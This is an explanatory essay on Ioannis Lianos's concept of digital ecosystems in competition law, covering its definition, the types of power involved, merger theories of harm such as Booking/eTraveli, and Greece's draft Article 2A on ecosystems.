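# Ioannis Lianos on digital ecosystems and the harm they can do to competition

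## What Lianos means by a digital ecosystem

The competition lawyer Ioannis Lianos uses the term "digital ecosystem" for a group of independent firms that work under shared technical and contractual rules and whose products are worth more together than apart. The usual example is a smartphone operating system with its app store, handset makers and app developers. Competition law mostly examines one market at a time, but Lianos argues that it should also assess the power a firm holds across such a group. His argument is relevant to mobile phones, online travel and banking and, more recently, to artificial intelligence, where chips, cloud computing, data and models depend on one another.

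Lianos is professor of global competition law and public policy at University College London. He became president of Greece's Hellenic Competition Commission in 2019, although he said in *Taking on vested interests in Greece*, an interview with The Counterbalance during his time there, that he had wanted a technical post instead. He is also a member of the UK Competition Appeal Tribunal, and he writes about ecosystems in a personal capacity. He does much of this work with others, especially Michael Jacobides, a strategy scholar at London Business School who advised the commission on the digital economy.

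### The gap in market-by-market analysis

A competition case usually starts with the relevant market, the set of products and places that compete closely enough for an authority to assess them together. The authority groups products by whether buyers would substitute one for another. Diesel and petrol vans, for example, belong in one market if enough buyers would switch to petrol vans when diesel vans became more expensive. In a case about a single firm's conduct, the authority then asks whether the firm is dominant in that market, meaning it has enough economic strength to act largely independently of rivals and customers. The authority also needs a theory of harm, an explanation of how the practice or merger would damage competition, and evidence to support it.

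Lianos thinks this sequence can miss a powerful firm. He told The Counterbalance that firms now build linked groups of products with themselves at the centre, and can use power in one market to create power in another. He gave the example of platforms in Greek tourism, banking and agriculture, which matter a great deal to the national economy but fall outside the Digital Markets Act, the EU regulation aimed at the very largest platforms. If none of them is dominant in any single market, the traditional tools do not apply to them either. He also said that data and personalised medicine are merging pharmaceuticals, healthcare and medical equipment, which used to be separate chains of production.

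*Competition Economics of Digital Ecosystems* (2020), a two-page note that Lianos and Jacobides wrote as Greece's contribution to an OECD committee meeting, claims that the "field" of competition has moved from the relevant product market to the ecosystem. Its example is a mobile device together with its operating system, app marketplace, apps, services and network. Jacobides and Lianos (2021) repeated the claim at article length in *Ecosystems and competition law in theory and practice*. The 2020 note asserts this shift without measuring it, so it works better as a reason to look beyond the single market than as proof that the single market no longer matters.

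A more technical version of the complaint concerns platforms that serve several groups at once. In *Towards a Legal Theory of Digital Ecosystems*, Lianos, Eller and Kleinschmitt observe that an authority that studies each side of a platform separately will overlook the feedback between them, since more sellers attract more buyers and vice versa. Studying the sides together helps, but the authority still ends up assessing dominance in one particular market and misses the dependencies that run through the rest of the ecosystem.

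### The definition, feature by feature

Lianos and colleagues define an ecosystem by four features. It has multiple independent actors, their contributions complement each other in a special way, and those contributions form a modular architecture. It also needs an alignment structure, with governance rules, to get the most joint value from its parts.

Independence here means making one's own decisions, regardless of ownership. Developers who sell through Google's Play Store, for example, keep considerable control over the design, functions and updates of their apps. Without that control, there would be a single integrated firm rather than an ecosystem.

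In the everyday sense, two products are complements when having one makes the other more useful, but Lianos and colleagues also require the link between them to be non-generic. This requirement comes from *Towards a theory of ecosystems* (Jacobides, Cennamo and Gawer, 2018), which uses a cup of tea as an example of a generic link. The drinker needs a cup, boiling water and a tea bag, but any cup will do, and the makers of cups and tea don't need to coordinate their investments. Nestlé's Nespresso business made the generic link between coffee and coffee machine specific by putting the coffee into proprietary capsules and encouraging manufacturers such as Braun and Krups to produce machines for them.

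A non-generic link can take two forms. In unique complementarity, one product does not function without the other. In supermodular complementarity, having more of one product raises the return from having more of another. Phone apps and operating systems are linked in both ways. An app does not run without the operating system, and the operating system gains value from having apps, though it would run without most of them.

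Modularity means that different organisations can make the parts of a system separately and join them at agreed points, but access to the system may still be restricted. Jacobides and colleagues point out that Apple's system is modular, yet Apple keeps some parts for itself, opens others to suppliers or to outside developers on strict criteria, and leaves a few open with little restriction. Special rules would be unnecessary if everything connected freely with everything else.

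The alignment structure supplies those rules. The term comes from *Ecosystem as Structure* (Adner, 2017). Ron Adner, a strategy scholar at Dartmouth College, defines an ecosystem by the set of partners who must interact for a promised benefit to reach the customer, and by the positions they agree to take. His example is a Michelin tyre called PAX, which drivers could keep using for 125 miles after a puncture. Earlier tyres had needed only a chain of two-party deals, between tyre maker and car maker and then between car maker and dealer. PAX clamped onto a special wheel rim, so garages needed new equipment to repair it. A sound contract between Michelin and a car maker could therefore fail if garages, which were not party to it, decided not to buy that equipment. Adner treats this as the defining feature of an ecosystem, which cannot be understood as the sum of its two-party contracts.

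### What the parts are worth together

The 2018 paper takes its account of supermodularity from the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts. For two products, A and B, the condition is short:

v(A,B) + v(none) ≥ v(A) + v(B)

Here v is the value to a customer, and v(none), the value of owning neither product, is normally zero. In an invented example, a phone is worth 10 on its own and a watch from a different company is worth 6. Together they are worth 22, because the watch can display the phone's messages and the phone can store the watch's readings. The left side is then 22 and the right side is 16. Lianos and his co-authors call this difference, here 6, the ecosystem glue, meaning the extra value of the whole over the sum of its parts.

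In the same example, a customer with no phone would pay 6 for the watch, and a customer who already has the phone would pay 12. Lianos (2026), in *Ecosystem Competition*, a set of slides for a talk in Washington, describes this as complementarity in consumption, where a buyer is willing to pay more for one good if they own the other. He also describes complementarity in production, where firms combine capabilities or make the parts of a system compatible.

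Two details of the arithmetic matter for a legal definition. First, the condition also holds, as an equality, for unrelated goods, since a phone worth 10 and a toaster worth 3 are worth 13 together. Glue therefore requires products to be worth strictly more together than separately. Second, with more than two products, there can be glue without supermodularity. In another invented example, three services are worth nothing singly, 3 in any pair and 4 all together. The whole is worth more than its parts however they are split, but the second service added 3 and the third only 1, so the return from adding more is falling and the relation is no longer supermodular. Jacobides and colleagues allow for this, remarking that the benefits may decline through saturation as an ecosystem grows. A mature app store could therefore have a lot of glue and very little supermodularity at the margin, and a court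 that took the definition literally would have to decide which of them counts.

The OECD note uses "glue" in a second sense, for the means of connection themselves: the programming interfaces through which outside apps connect, the algorithms and the contractual restrictions. The two senses are related because the connections produce the extra value, but a firm can tighten a contractual restriction without adding value for anyone.

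### Neither market, firm nor platform

According to Lianos and colleagues, firms in a market offer substitutes and coordinate mostly through prices, while firms in an ecosystem offer complements and also coordinate through common rules. In *Minding Competition in Complex Adaptive Social Systems*, Lianos (2024) adds a contrast from the sociologists Luc Boltanski and Eve Chiapello. A pure market transaction is momentary and more or less anonymous, whereas members of a network have lasting relations, depend on one another, and cooperate and compete at the same time, which business writers call "co-opetition".

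Unlike a firm, an ecosystem is not under full hierarchical control. A developer on Apple's system sets its own prices and decides what its app contains, within the specifications. Carliss Baldwin's *Design rules, volume 2* describes a balance between forces that pull the members together, giving them reasons to merge, and forces that push them apart. An ecosystem lasts only while its members neither merge into a few large firms nor separate into unrelated ones.

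Ecosystems are most often confused with platforms, because most well-known ecosystems have one. A platform is the technical infrastructure through which independent parties connect and transact, while an ecosystem consists of those parties and the rules they work under. Jacobides, Cennamo and Gawer (2020), in *Distinguishing between Platforms and Ecosystems*, treat the two as distinct concepts operating at different levels. Lianos regards the ecosystem as the broader idea and gives blockchain networks as an example of an ecosystem that may have no platform.

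That breadth separates his definition from an older one by the economist David Teece, which the OECD note quotes. Teece wrote in 2012 that an ecosystem relied on the technological leadership of one or two firms that provided a platform for the rest. Lianos and colleagues treat a leading firm as typical but not as part of the definition. Most of the remaining wording comes from Adner and, especially, from Jacobides and his co-authors. The lawyers add an interest in governance for its own sake. Strategy scholars study how ecosystems form and how firms profit from them, while Lianos, Eller and Kleinschmitt ask which private and public rules would make ecosystems produce value for society.

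### Orchestrators, complementors and three kinds of competition

The leading firm, where there is one, is the orchestrator. It decides who takes part, who does what and who gets what. Amazon and Airbnb do this through platforms they own, using contracts, reputation systems and code. The other firms are complementors, independent businesses whose products add value to the ecosystem, such as app developers or game studios. An orchestrator has to make sure that all the necessary complements exist. It can recruit more outside firms or build complements itself, but if it builds them, it competes with firms whose rules it sets. A firm can also take control after an ecosystem has formed. Jacobides and colleagues recount that hackers wrote the first iPhone apps and ended up in court, before Steve Jobs saw that Apple could regulate the unplanned ecosystem and profit from it.

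Lianos distinguishes three kinds of competition in his Washington slides, crediting the scheme in part to a presentation by the economist Bruno Carballa Smichowski. Ecosystems compete with each other, as PlayStation does with Xbox. Complementors inside one ecosystem compete with each other when their products are substitutes, as when two studios sell similar games for the same console. A complementor also competes with the orchestrator over how to divide the value they create together.

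The phone and the watch show how this last contest works. Suppose customers pay 10 for the phone and 12 for the watch. The watchmaker then gets all the glue until the phone maker, which controls the connection between the devices, charges for that connection. A fee of 5 leaves the watchmaker with 7, still one more than the watch would earn alone, so the watchmaker stays. The two firms do not sell substitutes, so an authority that defined markets by substitution would put phones and watches in separate markets and would not count this struggle as competition.

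A mainstream economist could reply that it should not, because customers pay 22 either way and the fee only moves money between two companies. Lianos answers first that competition is a social process in which rivals try to win over an audience, which may consist of investors or workers as well as consumers. On that view, substitutability was never the essence of competition. His second answer, which will persuade more sceptics, is that complementors are also potential competitors and sources of innovation. A watchmaker that keeps only 1 of the 6 has less money, and less reason, to develop the product that might one day replace the phone. How often that happens is an empirical question that the classification does not settle.

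### What the definition leaves open

The OECD note listed the boundaries of an ecosystem among its unanswered questions, and they remain hard to draw. For Adner, the promised benefit sets the boundary, so the same companies arranged in two different ways make two ecosystems. Jacobides and his co-authors end the ecosystem where complements become generic, though they also describe a continuum from generic to strict, and Nespresso shows that a firm can move a product along it. Samsung and Motorola, for example, both made handsets within Google's Android ecosystem, but by 2018 they were starting to tie key app developers to their own devices through device-specific interfaces, which created smaller ecosystems inside the large one. Samsung could therefore appear as an orchestrator or as one of Google's complementors, depending on where an authority drew the line.

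Lianos and Jacobides reply in the note that markets are hard to define too. That is fair, but there is a standard thought experiment for defining markets (would a small, lasting price rise drive away too many customers to be profitable?) and none yet for defining ecosystems. In his 2026 slides, Lianos goes further and calls market definition unnecessary, arguing that the focus should be on power and anticompetitive effects. An authority would still have to specify which group of firms it was examining for that power.

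Christopher Yoo, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that the concept adds anything. In *Ecosystems in Competition Law*, Yoo (2025) argues that the law already has principles for aftermarkets (such as spare parts or ink cartridges), bundles and vertical integration, and that a vague new category invites authorities to lump all large digital companies together. His point about vertical integration misses the definition given here, because vertical integration puts successive activities under one owner, while the ecosystem concept is meant for firms that stay separate. His objection to vagueness is harder to answer, because the definition depends heavily on the word "non-generic" and nobody has said how specific a link must be.

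Lianos himself adds to the difficulty. In *Digital Ecosystems and Competition Law*, a presentation to a United Nations expert group in Geneva, Lianos (2024) lists unique, supermodular and non-generic complementarities among the main elements of an ecosystem. On a later slide, about harm from mergers, he writes that the products "may not be related", and names both substitutes and complements as relations that may be missing. Taken literally, the two statements conflict. The most likely way to reconcile them, which Lianos does not spell out, is that the products may be unrelated for the customer and still complementary in production. A shopper may see no connection between buying shoes and taking out a loan, but a company that offers both can use the record of purchases to assess the borrower. In support of this reading, Lianos calls compatibility in creating shared networks and resources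 the essential issue on the same slide. But almost any two lines of business that draw on one customer database might then qualify, and the definition would come close to the catch-all that Yoo objects to.

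## How power in an ecosystem can harm competition

Wherever an authority draws an ecosystem's boundary, it still has to show that a firm inside has power and that this power could weaken competition. Lianos and Carballa-Smichowski argue in *A Coat of Many Colours* (2022) that the usual concept of market power, which concerns price and output in a relevant market, does not cover much of the power that firms hold in the digital economy. They distinguish seven types of power. The table follows the version in Lianos's 2026 slides, but its examples are invented.

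| Type of power | Where it comes from | Example | Existing metric or model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion | The other side has no reasonable alternative | A developer accepts worse terms because no other app store reaches its customers | No |
| Process-based | Credible threats to reduce another firm's gains | A phone maker threatens to remove an app | Yes |
| Standard market power | The structure of the market | A phone maker raises prices and keeps its customers | Yes |
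| Bottleneck | Control of something others need, or users who rarely switch | A phone maker denies a watch access to messages | Yes |
| Social exchange | One partner depends on the other more than the reverse | A watchmaker accepts a small share of the joint value | No |
| Panopticon | A network position that yields valuable information | An app store owner sees which apps sell and copies them | No |
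| Architectural | Influence over how an industry is organised | A phone maker makes all apps use its payment system | No |

Competition economists have metrics or models for only three of the seven types of power. The theory is most distinctive in describing bottleneck, social exchange, panopticon and architectural power, which work along a value chain or ecosystem rather than between direct rivals. Of these four, only bottleneck power has an established measure. The types also overlap, so an authority could easily count one fact twice. For example, a phone maker that removes an app uses its bottleneck and carries out a threat at the same time.

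Social exchange power comes from unequal dependence. Lianos takes the idea from the sociologist Richard Emerson, who held that people depend on someone more when they want what that person controls, and less when they can get it elsewhere. Suppose, for the phone and watch that are worth 6 more together than apart, that a second watchmaker could produce 5 of that 6 with the same phone. The phone maker loses only 1 by changing partners, but the original watchmaker loses all 6 if no other phone connects to its watch. The phone maker can therefore demand a fee of 5 even if its share of phone sales is modest.

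Panopticon power takes its name from Jeremy Bentham's prison, where one guard could watch every inmate. Lianos (2021) notes in *Computational Competition Law and Economics*, a Greek competition authority report that he directed, that firms may willingly give a hub their information because the hub is convenient or because they trust it more than they trust each other. According to the report, architectural power matters most when a new general-purpose technology arrives and firms compete to decide how the industry will work.

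### Measuring a firm's position

Lianos hopes to fill part of the measurement gap with network analysis, which maps firms as points and their dealings as lines. His Geneva slides describe three measures. Degree centrality counts a firm's direct connections, betweenness centrality counts how often it lies on the shortest route between two others, and closeness centrality measures how quickly it can reach the rest of the network. A supermarket that buys from forty pasta makers has high degree centrality. A wholesaler with few customers can still have high betweenness centrality if it is the only route from mainland mills to island shops. Lianos illustrates the approach with a map of sales between Greek pasta suppliers and supermarkets in 2019.

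The 2021 report turns betweenness into a score for power. In its example, one retailer buys from two suppliers and another, in a separate value chain, buys from four. Every product passes through the retailer, so each retailer has a betweenness of 1. Each supplier accounts for one route to the customer, which gives it 0.5 in the smaller chain and 0.25 in the larger one. Lianos and his team square these numbers and take each firm's share of the total:

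- Retailer with two suppliers: 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 0.67
- Retailer with four suppliers: 1 / (1 + 4 × 0.0625) = 0.80

The score matches the intuition that a buyer gains power as it has more suppliers and each one matters less. But it leaves out the alternatives that Emerson emphasised. A supplier with a thriving export business gets the same score as one with nowhere else to sell, and so does the maker of the one brand that every shopper insists on.

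To measure panopticon power, the report calculates each firm's share of the available data by volume and by quality, combines the two shares using weights, and adds up the squares of the results, as authorities already do with market shares. Suppose an online retailer and a shop make the same number of sales, but the retailer's records score 0.9 for quality and the shop's score 0.3. If only volume counts, each firm has half and the index is 0.5, the lowest possible for two firms. If only quality counts, the shares are 0.75 and 0.25 and the index is 0.625. An authority has to use judgement to choose the weights and quality scores, so two careful analysts could get different results for the same firms.

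Lianos warns that a firm's central position proves power only if other firms depend on it. He cites the sociologist Mark Granovetter, who pointed out that it matters whether dealing with one partner rules out dealing with others. Where it doesn't, the central firm may just be a useful broker. An authority can therefore use a map of sales to decide where to look for power, but it still has to find out what each firm would do if it lost its main partner.

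### Lock-in and leveraging in numbers

Jacobides and Lianos describe ecosystems as groups of firms that lock in their customers and exploit bottlenecks. Lock-in means that users or complementors would lose so much by leaving that they stay even when a better alternative exists. This can happen without a contract that forbids leaving, as the phone and watch show. Suppose a rival launches a phone worth 12, against 10 for the original, that does not connect to the watch. A customer who switches phones and keeps the watch gets 12 + 6 = 18, less than the original pair's 22, so at equal prices the customer stays. To win, the rival would have to make a phone worth more than 16, or charge at least 4 less.

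If the watch connected equally well to both phones, the new combination would be worth 12 + 6 + 6 = 24 and the customer would switch. The rival loses because of the missing connection. That alone doesn't establish harm, since the customer is better off with 22 than with 18, and the phone maker may have spent heavily on making the connection work.

Leveraging means using power in one market to gain or protect power in another. Suppose the phone maker is the orchestrator and now sells its own watch, so it makes both products in the pair worth 22. A competing watch, also worth 6 alone, connects less well to the same phone, and that pair is worth 18, a handicap of 4. The orchestrator then closes the interface through which the competing watch reads messages. The mixed pair falls to 16, the sum of its parts, and the handicap grows to 6, although the orchestrator's own pair is still worth 22. Customers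 with the competing watch have lost 2, nobody has gained a better product, and the orchestrator can charge up to 2 more for its watch before buyers prefer the alternative.

### Harm without bundling

The closed interface is an example of foreclosure, which means shutting rivals out of customers or inputs they need to compete. Authorities know how to examine it. When a merger joins firms that do not compete with each other, the European Commission has usually asked whether the merged firm could foreclose rivals, whether it would have an incentive to, and what the effect would be. The typical methods of foreclosure are withholding an input and selling two products only as a bundle.

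Lianos wants to go beyond this. In his Geneva slides, under a heading phrased as a question, he proposes that strengthening the ecosystem glue can itself be the harm. An authority would then not need to predict that the merged firm will bundle its products.

Suppose the orchestrator in the example buys a company whose software raises the value of the orchestrator's pair from 22 to 24, and leaves every interface open. The competing watch still makes a pair worth 18, but its handicap has again grown from 4 to 6. Customers are better off at first, but what Lianos calls a "winner-takes-most" process could harm them later. More sales attract more complements, and more complements bring more sales. People choose Windows for its apps, for example, even when they would prefer a Mac on its own merits. If the competing watch loses enough buyers, developers stop writing for it and the handicap grows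 again. Eventually the orchestrator may face so little competition that it can raise prices or stop improving its products. Anyone advancing this theory of harm has to show that the later loss is likely and outweighs the early gain.

The same slide lists a fuller treatment, "A Co-opetition theory of harm for Ecosystems", by the economist Nicholas Economides and Lianos, as work in progress in 2024. It still seems to be unpublished, and it is not in the bibliography of Lianos's February 2026 slides. In other writing, Lianos asks how firms that cooperate and compete at once should divide the surplus from doing so. A co-opetition theory could therefore address an orchestrator that uses what it gains from cooperation, such as a developer's sales data or reliance on an interface, to compete against the same developer. Nobody can test the theory against a case until Economides and Lianos set out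 its steps.

### Booking and eTraveli

The best real test so far is Booking Holdings' attempt to buy eTraveli, a Swedish online flight agency. Booking Holdings, which owns Booking.com, agreed to the purchase in November 2021 for about €1.63 billion. The European Commission blocked it in *Case M.10615* (2023). The law firm Weil calls this the first time the Commission had blocked a deal purely over ecosystem concerns. The UK competition authority had considered similar concerns but cleared the deal in September 2022, and the US Federal Trade Commission cleared it at around the same time.

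Booking had close to 70% of the European market for hotel bookings through online travel agencies. eTraveli was the second-largest online agency for flights, where Booking was not dominant. The Commission reasoned that travellers who booked flights with the merged company would see its hotels and book those too. More travellers would attract more hotels, which would attract still more travellers, and competing hotel agencies would find it harder to grow. Leveraging usually runs from a market that a firm dominates into one that it doesn't, but here it ran from flights into hotels, which Booking already dominated.

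The EU's General Court (2026) upheld the ban on 9 September and accepted this "reverse" leveraging as a valid theory, but it agreed with much of Booking's criticism of the evidence. According to Weil, the Commission had reportedly estimated that the deal would add 3 to 4 percentage points to Booking's share of the hotel market. The Court found errors in the calculation and concluded that the true figure might be only a few tenths of a point. The Commission had not shown that hotels would move more rooms to Booking or leave other agencies, or that Booking could charge them higher commissions.

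The Court upheld the ban because it allowed the Commission to rely on qualitative evidence, including Booking's own "connected trip" strategy of selling flights, hotels and other services together. The Court also held that a merger can do harm by making an existing lack of competition permanent. It expected this because network effects were strong and Booking was far ahead of its rivals, so even a small gain could reinforce its lead. A second reason was that flights were one of the few ways of reaching hotel customers that Booking did not yet dominate.

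The argument about flights as a route to customers is the more convincing of the two. In *Digital ecosystem mergers*, a brief written before the judgment, the consultancy Copenhagen Economics points out that network effects can weaken as a platform grows, since one more user adds little to a platform that already has most of them. A few tenths of a point might then change almost nothing. The consultancy accepts that a merger could still raise barriers by removing a route through which rivals would have gained users. But Booking and eTraveli had a commercial agreement before the merger, and Stockopedia reported that Booking argued at the hearing that the Commission had wrongly identified what would have happened without the deal. The Court rejected that argument.

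Lianos cites the Commission's decision as an example of the ecosystem idea entering competition law. The decision supports his claim that harm can occur without bundling. It fits his definition of an ecosystem less well, because the merger would have put both businesses under one owner, and a flight and a hotel room are normally generic complements, like a cup and a tea bag. The Commission also relied on dominance in an ordinary relevant market, which Lianos thinks an authority does not need.

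Commentators disagree about how far the judgment reaches. Weil warns that the Commission could now block even the smallest purchase by a company with a strong position. Schrepel (2026), in *Keeping a market where it is can now be the harm*, agrees that the Court broke new ground by treating the preservation of a weak market as harm, but thinks the ruling has narrow limits. Nieuws.nl reported on 18 November 2026 that Booking was contesting the ban again (*Booking vecht verbod op overname Etraveli opnieuw aan*). According to BFM Bourse (*Booking conteste l'interdiction d'acheter son concurrent Etraveli*), Booking says the General Court undervalued the deal's benefits for competition. An appeal to the Court of Justice can raise only points of law, so Booking would have to identify a legal error rather than ask the judges to weigh the benefits again.

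### Rival theories of harm

In the Booking theory, which lawyers usually call entrenchment, an acquirer already strong in its core market buys something that makes its position harder to challenge. Copenhagen Economics infers from past cases that authorities look for a combination of a strong core position, a plausible way for the purchase to reinforce it, and a scarce and valuable target. The Commission raised no such objection when Amazon bought the film studio MGM, because it thought the link between films and Amazon's marketplace was too weak. It also let Google buy Photomath, an app that solves equations, because other companies offered the same function. These conditions give entrenchment clearer limits than Lianos's version has, but they would exclude a Greek tourism platform that connects many markets and dominates none.

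The economists Régibeau and Rockett (2024), in *Competition policy for conglomerates, platforms, and eco-systems*, prefer "defensive foreclosure", in which a firm acts in one market to protect its dominance in another. Their main example is the Commission's 2004 case against Microsoft. Windows was strong because many applications ran on it. As companies connected their computers to central servers, developers might have started writing applications for servers instead, and Windows would have lost its advantage. The Commission objected that Microsoft was making rival servers work less well with Windows. Microsoft was protecting its position at the centre of the ecosystem from servers, which had begun as a complement to Windows.

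A merger can serve the same purpose. In what Régibeau calls the "kernel" theory, the target may never compete with any of the buyer's products, but it could grow into the centre of a different ecosystem or a second centre within the buyer's own. This gives an authority a specific threat to investigate, although proving it can take a long chain of predictions. When Microsoft bought the games company Activision, the Commission and the UK authority considered whether control of popular games would strengthen Microsoft in cloud computing and so protect Windows. Both authorities dropped the argument, which had six steps, two of them highly speculative.

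*Ecosystem Mergers and Unilateral Effects*, a framework published in April 2026, starts from authorities' inconsistent treatment of these mergers, some as deals between competitors and others as deals between non-competitors, even though the economic issues were much the same. In ordinary merger control, "unilateral effects" are the price rises or quality cuts that become profitable once a merger removes a competitor. In the phone and watch example, the test would be whether the watchmaker, alone or with other partners, could have offered customers an alternative to the phone maker's whole system. If so, a merger would remove a competitor even though phones and watches are not substitutes. Lianos's theory can apply where no such competitor can be identified, which makes it broader and harder to disprove.

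### When the glue is also the benefit

All these theories face the problem that users value the links between an ecosystem's products, such as having their messages on their watch or booking a hotel alongside their flight. Régibeau and Rockett insist that an improvement in what a company offers can never be a theory of harm by itself, because penalising it would create an "efficiency offence" and leave consumers worse off. They require something more, such as a scarce target that rivals cannot replace. They add that people who foresee lock-in presumably join an ecosystem only if they expect a net benefit, but that argument assumes more foresight than many phone buyers have.

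Lianos acknowledges the difficulty in his Geneva slides, where he notes that some may count the efficiencies as part of the theory of harm. One way to address it is to weigh early effects against later ones. When Google bought Fitbit, which makes health-tracking watches, the Commission accepted that better-targeted advertising might benefit advertisers at first. It expected higher prices and less innovation later, once competitors could no longer challenge Google, and judged that these harms would probably outweigh the gain. But an early benefit is much easier to observe than a price rise some years away, and an authority that always trusted its long-run predictions could block almost any improvement by a leading firm.

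Lianos, Eller and Kleinschmitt focus on who receives the value an ecosystem creates. Supporters of the "natural order" account of orchestration take the orchestrator's private rules as given and assume that they work better than regulation. They draw on transaction cost economics, which explains organisations by the cost of making and enforcing deals, and on theories that attribute a firm's success to its special resources and capabilities. Supporters of the "power" account see the same rules as a deliberate strategy for collecting profits and call for public intervention. Lianos and colleagues reject the natural order account, but they also find the power account too simple, because an ecosystem needs private governance to function and to produce social value. They would combine it with public rules, because they think private governance alone lets the orchestrator take a disproportionate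 share of what everyone created together.

This is a good answer to anyone who infers that an ecosystem's rules must be fair because the ecosystem is valuable. It is a weaker answer to Régibeau and Rockett, because it depends on whether complementors with a small share innovate less, which is unsettled. Lianos and colleagues also need a standard for "disproportionate". An equal split of the glue would give the phone maker and the watchmaker 3 each, but a phone maker that had paid for the whole connection could reasonably claim more. Lianos leaves open what a fair division would be.

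The reply does help with the choice of remedy. The competing watch had the same handicap of 6 whether the orchestrator closed an interface or improved its own products, but the closure hurt customers and the improvement benefited them. An authority that accepted the argument of Lianos and colleagues could allow the improvement and regulate the terms of access instead, for example by limiting the connection fee or requiring the phone maker to keep the interface open.

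## Turning the idea into a legal test

In 2021 Greece came close to prohibiting the abuse of power in an ecosystem of structural importance for competition. Lianos chaired the committee that drafted the prohibition, Article 2A of a bill, and headed the authority that would have enforced it. According to the law firm Zepos & Yannopoulos (2021), the government published the bill for consultation on 6 August and extended the deadline to 3 September. Article 2A never became law, but it is still the most concrete account of what Lianos thinks an authority should have to prove.

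### The draft article, step by step

Lianos wanted Article 2A for firms such as tourism platforms in Greece, which may not dominate any single market. Business Daily's *The crucial battle over supervision of ecosystems* names Airbnb, Booking.com and Expedia, which can affect how much tourism income reaches hotels and landlords. Tourism makes up about 25% of Greek GDP. Suppose one of these platforms moves a hotel down its search results because the hotel sells rooms for less on its own website. In that case, Article 2A would have required the authority to answer four questions.

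The authority would first ask whether there is an ecosystem. According to DLA Piper's *Special competition rules on digital ecosystems* (2021), the draft offered two definitions. An ecosystem could be either a network of linked and largely interdependent activities that different firms aim at the same users, or a platform that connects such activities. A booking site easily meets the second definition. As DLA Piper summarises them, neither definition requires the non-generic complementarity that Lianos and his co-authors insist on elsewhere. In his 2026 slides, Lianos lists further signs of an ecosystem, including feedback between groups of users and sunk costs that lock complementors in. For example, a hotel that has collected hundreds of reviews on one site loses them if it leaves.

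Next, the authority would ask whether the ecosystem is important enough. An earlier version, described in the Greek authority's note for the OECD's *Competition Enforcement and Regulatory Alternatives* (2021), used the term "paramount importance", which the August draft changed to structural importance. The main question was whether staying out of the ecosystem would substantially affect other firms' business. The authority would consider the ecosystem's revenue or market share relative to a sector of the Greek economy, its access to business users and sensitive data, and how much other firms needed it to reach Greek suppliers and customers.

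The article would not apply to an ecosystem if users had at least four independent and viable alternatives. Lianos describes this as a way to rebut a presumption. DLA Piper thought the number gave firms some legal certainty but might look arbitrary, because the government's impact assessment did not explain the choice of four. In tourism, Airbnb, Booking.com and Expedia make three, so the whole case could depend on whether a fourth site was viable and whether the accused platform counted towards the total. It would also matter whether the authority counted alternatives for travellers or for hotels, since a traveller can compare four sites in a few minutes, but a hotel that leaves one site loses the travellers who use only that site.

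To settle these points, the authority would have to find out where hotels and travellers would go instead, which is much the same question as in market definition. Lianos's own draft would therefore have required a good part of the exercise that he says an authority does not need to carry out.

The third question is whether one firm controls the ecosystem. An ecosystem can be very important to an economy without any one member controlling it, as with some blockchain networks. The authority would therefore look for a firm that controls necessary resources, sets the rules of access, has more bargaining power than its users and leaves them no alternative. These signs overlap with the types of power described above. A booking platform that writes its own ranking rules would probably count as setting the rules of access, but the authority would still need evidence that hotels depend on it.

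Finally, the authority would have to prove abuse. According to the Greek note to the OECD, it would have to explain how the ecosystem was failing and identify the practices at fault. In the hotel example, it might argue that the demotion discourages hotels from selling rooms more cheaply elsewhere. The platform might reply that travellers find hotels on its site and then book directly, so it earns no commission. DLA Piper reports that the authority could consider such justifications, although the draft listed them among the factors for judging structural importance. This is odd, because a good reason for demoting a hotel does not make the platform less important.

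Booking.com is no longer a good example of the gap, because the European Commission treated it as dominant in the eTraveli case and in 2024 designated its parent a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act. Airbnb and Expedia are better examples.

### Why the article disappeared

Sources at the competition authority told Business Daily that the Ministry of Development had deleted the ecosystem provision before sending the bill to Parliament. The contents of the bill, the Greek Ministry of Development and Investments' *Εκσυγχρονισμός του δικαίου ανταγωνισμού για την ψηφιακή εποχή* ("Modernisation of competition law for the digital age"), support their account, going directly from a new Article 1A, on invitations to collude, to merger rules. The Hellenic Competition Commission identifies the resulting act as Law 4886/2022.

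In his 2024 Geneva slides, Lianos listed Article 2A as the "first competition law provision on ecosystems", without mentioning that it was a draft Greece had not enacted. Whether it was first also depends on how one reads other countries' laws, since the authority's own sources told Business Daily that Germany and Austria had already passed similar rules.

In his 2026 slides, Lianos blames the withdrawal on opposition from the "telecom oligopoly and business interests". He had told The Counterbalance in 2021 that some oligopolistic industries strongly opposed the bill. Yet he also said publicly that the ecosystem provision had nothing to do with telecoms, where a separate regulator enforces competition law. He pointed out that the August text had left that regulator's responsibilities unchanged.

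In the letter *Greek draft law "Modernization of Competition Law for the Digital Age"* (2021), the European consumer organisation BEUC and two Greek consumer groups urged the minister to submit the bill in December. They welcomed it partly because it would let the competition authority intervene in telecoms, and complained that Greek mobile prices were more than twice the EU average. Telecom companies may therefore have been opposing a different part of the bill, or a later version of it, and that dispute may have hurt the ecosystem article.

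The article had business support, including from SETE, the Greek tourism confederation. Neither Lianos nor Business Daily gives the opponents' own reasons. Some may have wanted to protect their profits, as Lianos implies, while others may have shared DLA Piper's concern that the rules were too open-ended for a firm to know in advance whether it was complying.

### How far existing law goes

Without a statute, an authority has to fit the ecosystem idea into ordinary competition law. The EU's General Court allowed some scope for this in *Google Android* (case T-604/18), its 2022 judgment on the contracts Google used to promote its search engine on Android phones. In paragraphs 116 and 117, which Lianos quotes, the Court recognised that the markets in a digital ecosystem may overlap or be connected because their products complement each other. An authority may therefore need to examine competition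 at several levels, including competition from other ecosystems such as Apple's.

Lianos and colleagues think this may allow a more holistic approach. The step is modest, because the Court described an ecosystem as made up of relevant markets. The Commission still had to define those markets and show that Google was dominant in them. The wider ecosystem helped to explain how strong Google's position was.

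Google used the same idea in its defence. It had barred phone makers that wanted its apps from selling devices that ran incompatible versions of Android. Google argued that these "forks" would fragment Android and that it needed the restriction to protect the ecosystem. The Court disagreed, reasoning in paragraph 880 that Android had grown so fast from the early 2010s that a threat to its survival could hardly have lasted throughout the period. This reasoning depends on Android's size and history, so the same defence might work better for a younger ecosystem that had few users and faced incompatible versions. Google appealed, and in June 2025 Advocate General Juliane Kokott advised the Court of Justice to dismiss the appeal.

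The Commission's 2024 notice on market definition gives more practical guidance. Paragraph 104 says that some ecosystems consist of a core product and several secondary products connected to it, for instance by technological links. For these, the Commission may apply the principles it uses for aftermarkets or treat a bundle of secondary products as a market. Where neither approach works, it considers network effects, switching costs and whether customers use several services at once.

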